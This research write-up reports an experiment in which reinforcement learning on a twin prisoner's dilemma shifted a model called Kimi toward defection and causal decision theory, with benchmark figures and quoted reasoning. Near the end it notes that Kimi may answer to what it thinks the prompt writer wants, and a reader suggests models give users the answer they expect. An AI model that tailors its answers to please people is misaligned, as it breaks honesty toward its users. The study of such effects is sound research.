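Earlier work gave reason to expect the pressure towards defection. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. Their example is a company that tests a careful and an aggressive driving style for its autonomous cars on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so the test may favour careful driving. If the company then always uses that style, other drivers may learn this and start cutting the cars off.

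The learners in their theorems estimate the reward from each act and choose the act with the highest estimate more and more often. In a version of Newcomb's problem that follows Aaronson's rule, the probability that the opaque box is full equals p, the learner's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. Taking both pays 5 more whatever p is, so the learner learns to take both and earns 5 per round, although it would earn 10 if it always took one.

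Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act it still chooses is best given that policy. Against a copy in the donation game, it can therefore settle only on defection. In the High–Low game, it could settle on High, on Low or on a particular mixture of the two. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box indefinitely, because it never discovers that taking both would pay more. Likewise, if Kimi never defects on a prompt, training on that prompt does not push it toward defection.

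Some learners never settle on a policy. When the two cities in Death in Damascus are equally good, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the act it currently rates highest can't do that, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts that has a ratifiable policy, but in which even a learner that changes its probabilities gradually almost surely never settles.

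These theorems don't cover Kimi, whose training adjusts the probabilities of whole attempts without first estimating the value of each act. Bell and colleagues left such methods for later work. They also cite earlier studies in which learners that assign values to whole policies end up with the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. The CDT-like result therefore comes from evaluating acts separately rather than from learning itself.

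Later research studies the same problem under other names. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods repeatedly retrained a policy while holding fixed the environment's response to the previous one. These methods sought a policy that further retraining would leave unchanged, but such a policy was not the best available. The paper looks for a method that reaches the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents for simple Newcomb-like problems. These agents plan for the worst expected outcome consistent with their uncertainty. The paper cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

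### What the training did to the model's opinions

None of this work showed whether learning to defect would also change a model's answers about decision theory. The experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT. Its other answers were seldom EDT and mostly FDT and similar theories, which, like EDT, usually favour cooperating with a copy.

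They also used DTBench, a benchmark of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group, 407 of these have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories, while the other 130 ask for the model's own view. After the training, 24 of Kimi's answers to those 130 questions changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

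Only three of the 24 changed answers were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were about the stag hunt, and three were abstract. So the change extended well beyond the kind of game used in training. Kimi still got just under 90% right on the questions that have a correct answer, and the experimenters found at most a very slight loss of ability, so confusion about the theories probably doesn't explain the change.

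A likelier explanation is that most written arguments for defecting against a copy are causal. The training reinforces whole attempts, including the reasoning that leads to the choice, so it makes both defection and those arguments more likely. Some readers thought FDT would also recommend defecting in this set-up. One of them added that the result still makes sense, because the argument for defecting is more straightforward under CDT.

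The experimenters stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and designed the training to produce the effect cheaply. Companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so closely resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction, perhaps more weakly and less consistently, but there could be far more of it. The experimenters have no good estimate of its effect, and think that training a model directly towards other views might easily override it.

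Other models have so far moved the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Claude models that understand decision theory better agree more with EDT on the same benchmark. Replying to a reader who saw a conflict, someone who helped develop the benchmark suggested that AI companies may not yet do much of the relevant training.

Choosing EDT's answers also doesn't show that a model accepts EDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it thought FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose CDT's answer in 10. The benchmark has no separate category for FDT, so some of Kimi's "EDT-only" answers before training may have come from similar reasoning.

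### The regress in the model's own words

Kimi's written reasoning shows a model going round the circle. On the first training step, its reasoning about the two stalls changes direction several times:

1. Slashing the price pays more whatever the other stall does. The copy will see this too, so both will slash and get 0.
2. Both would do better by holding the price, but the copy could still slash, so holding is a mistake.
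3. Identical reasoning should lead to identical choices. The only possible outcomes are then 1 each or 0 each, so holding is better.
4. The copy might still follow the argument for slashing, "just as I might".
5. Different random seeds could make slashing safer, but the prompt stresses that the two are the same, so hold.

In the second step, Kimi holds the copy's choice fixed and varies its own, and in the third it lets both vary together. It ends by treating a match as certain, which is too strong because the copies sample their words independently. Kimi's wavering is another reason to doubt a match, since another copy could easily stop at a different point in the argument. Kimi also guesses that such puzzles are usually designed to elicit cooperation, so it may be responding partly to what it thinks the prompt's writer wants.

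Halfway through training, Kimi explicitly considers the fixed points. Whether it concludes that it should slash or hold, its copy will do the same. It chooses to hold because the payoff is higher when both hold than when both slash. By step 70 it slashes. It still assumes that its copy reasons identically, but now infers that both will conclude that slashing is better, much as Binmore argued about twins.

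In these transcripts, Kimi's prediction about its copy agrees with its own choice both before and after training. Training moved it from one self-consistent answer to another without exposing a contradiction in the first. In the final transcript, Kimi dismisses the possibility of influencing the other stall but doesn't answer the evidential argument it had accepted earlier. Since the updates rewarded defection whether or not the reasoning for it was sound, Kimi's change of mind is no evidence that evidential reasoning is incoherent.

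The model also didn't acquire a consistent causal view. When the experimenters asked it 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it never said yes before training and said yes 18 times after. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. Its reasoning on that question usually ended in agreement with the forum. One reader suggested that models simply give the answer they expect the user to want. That could explain why the wording matters so much, but not why the answers to the first question changed, since its wording stayed the same.
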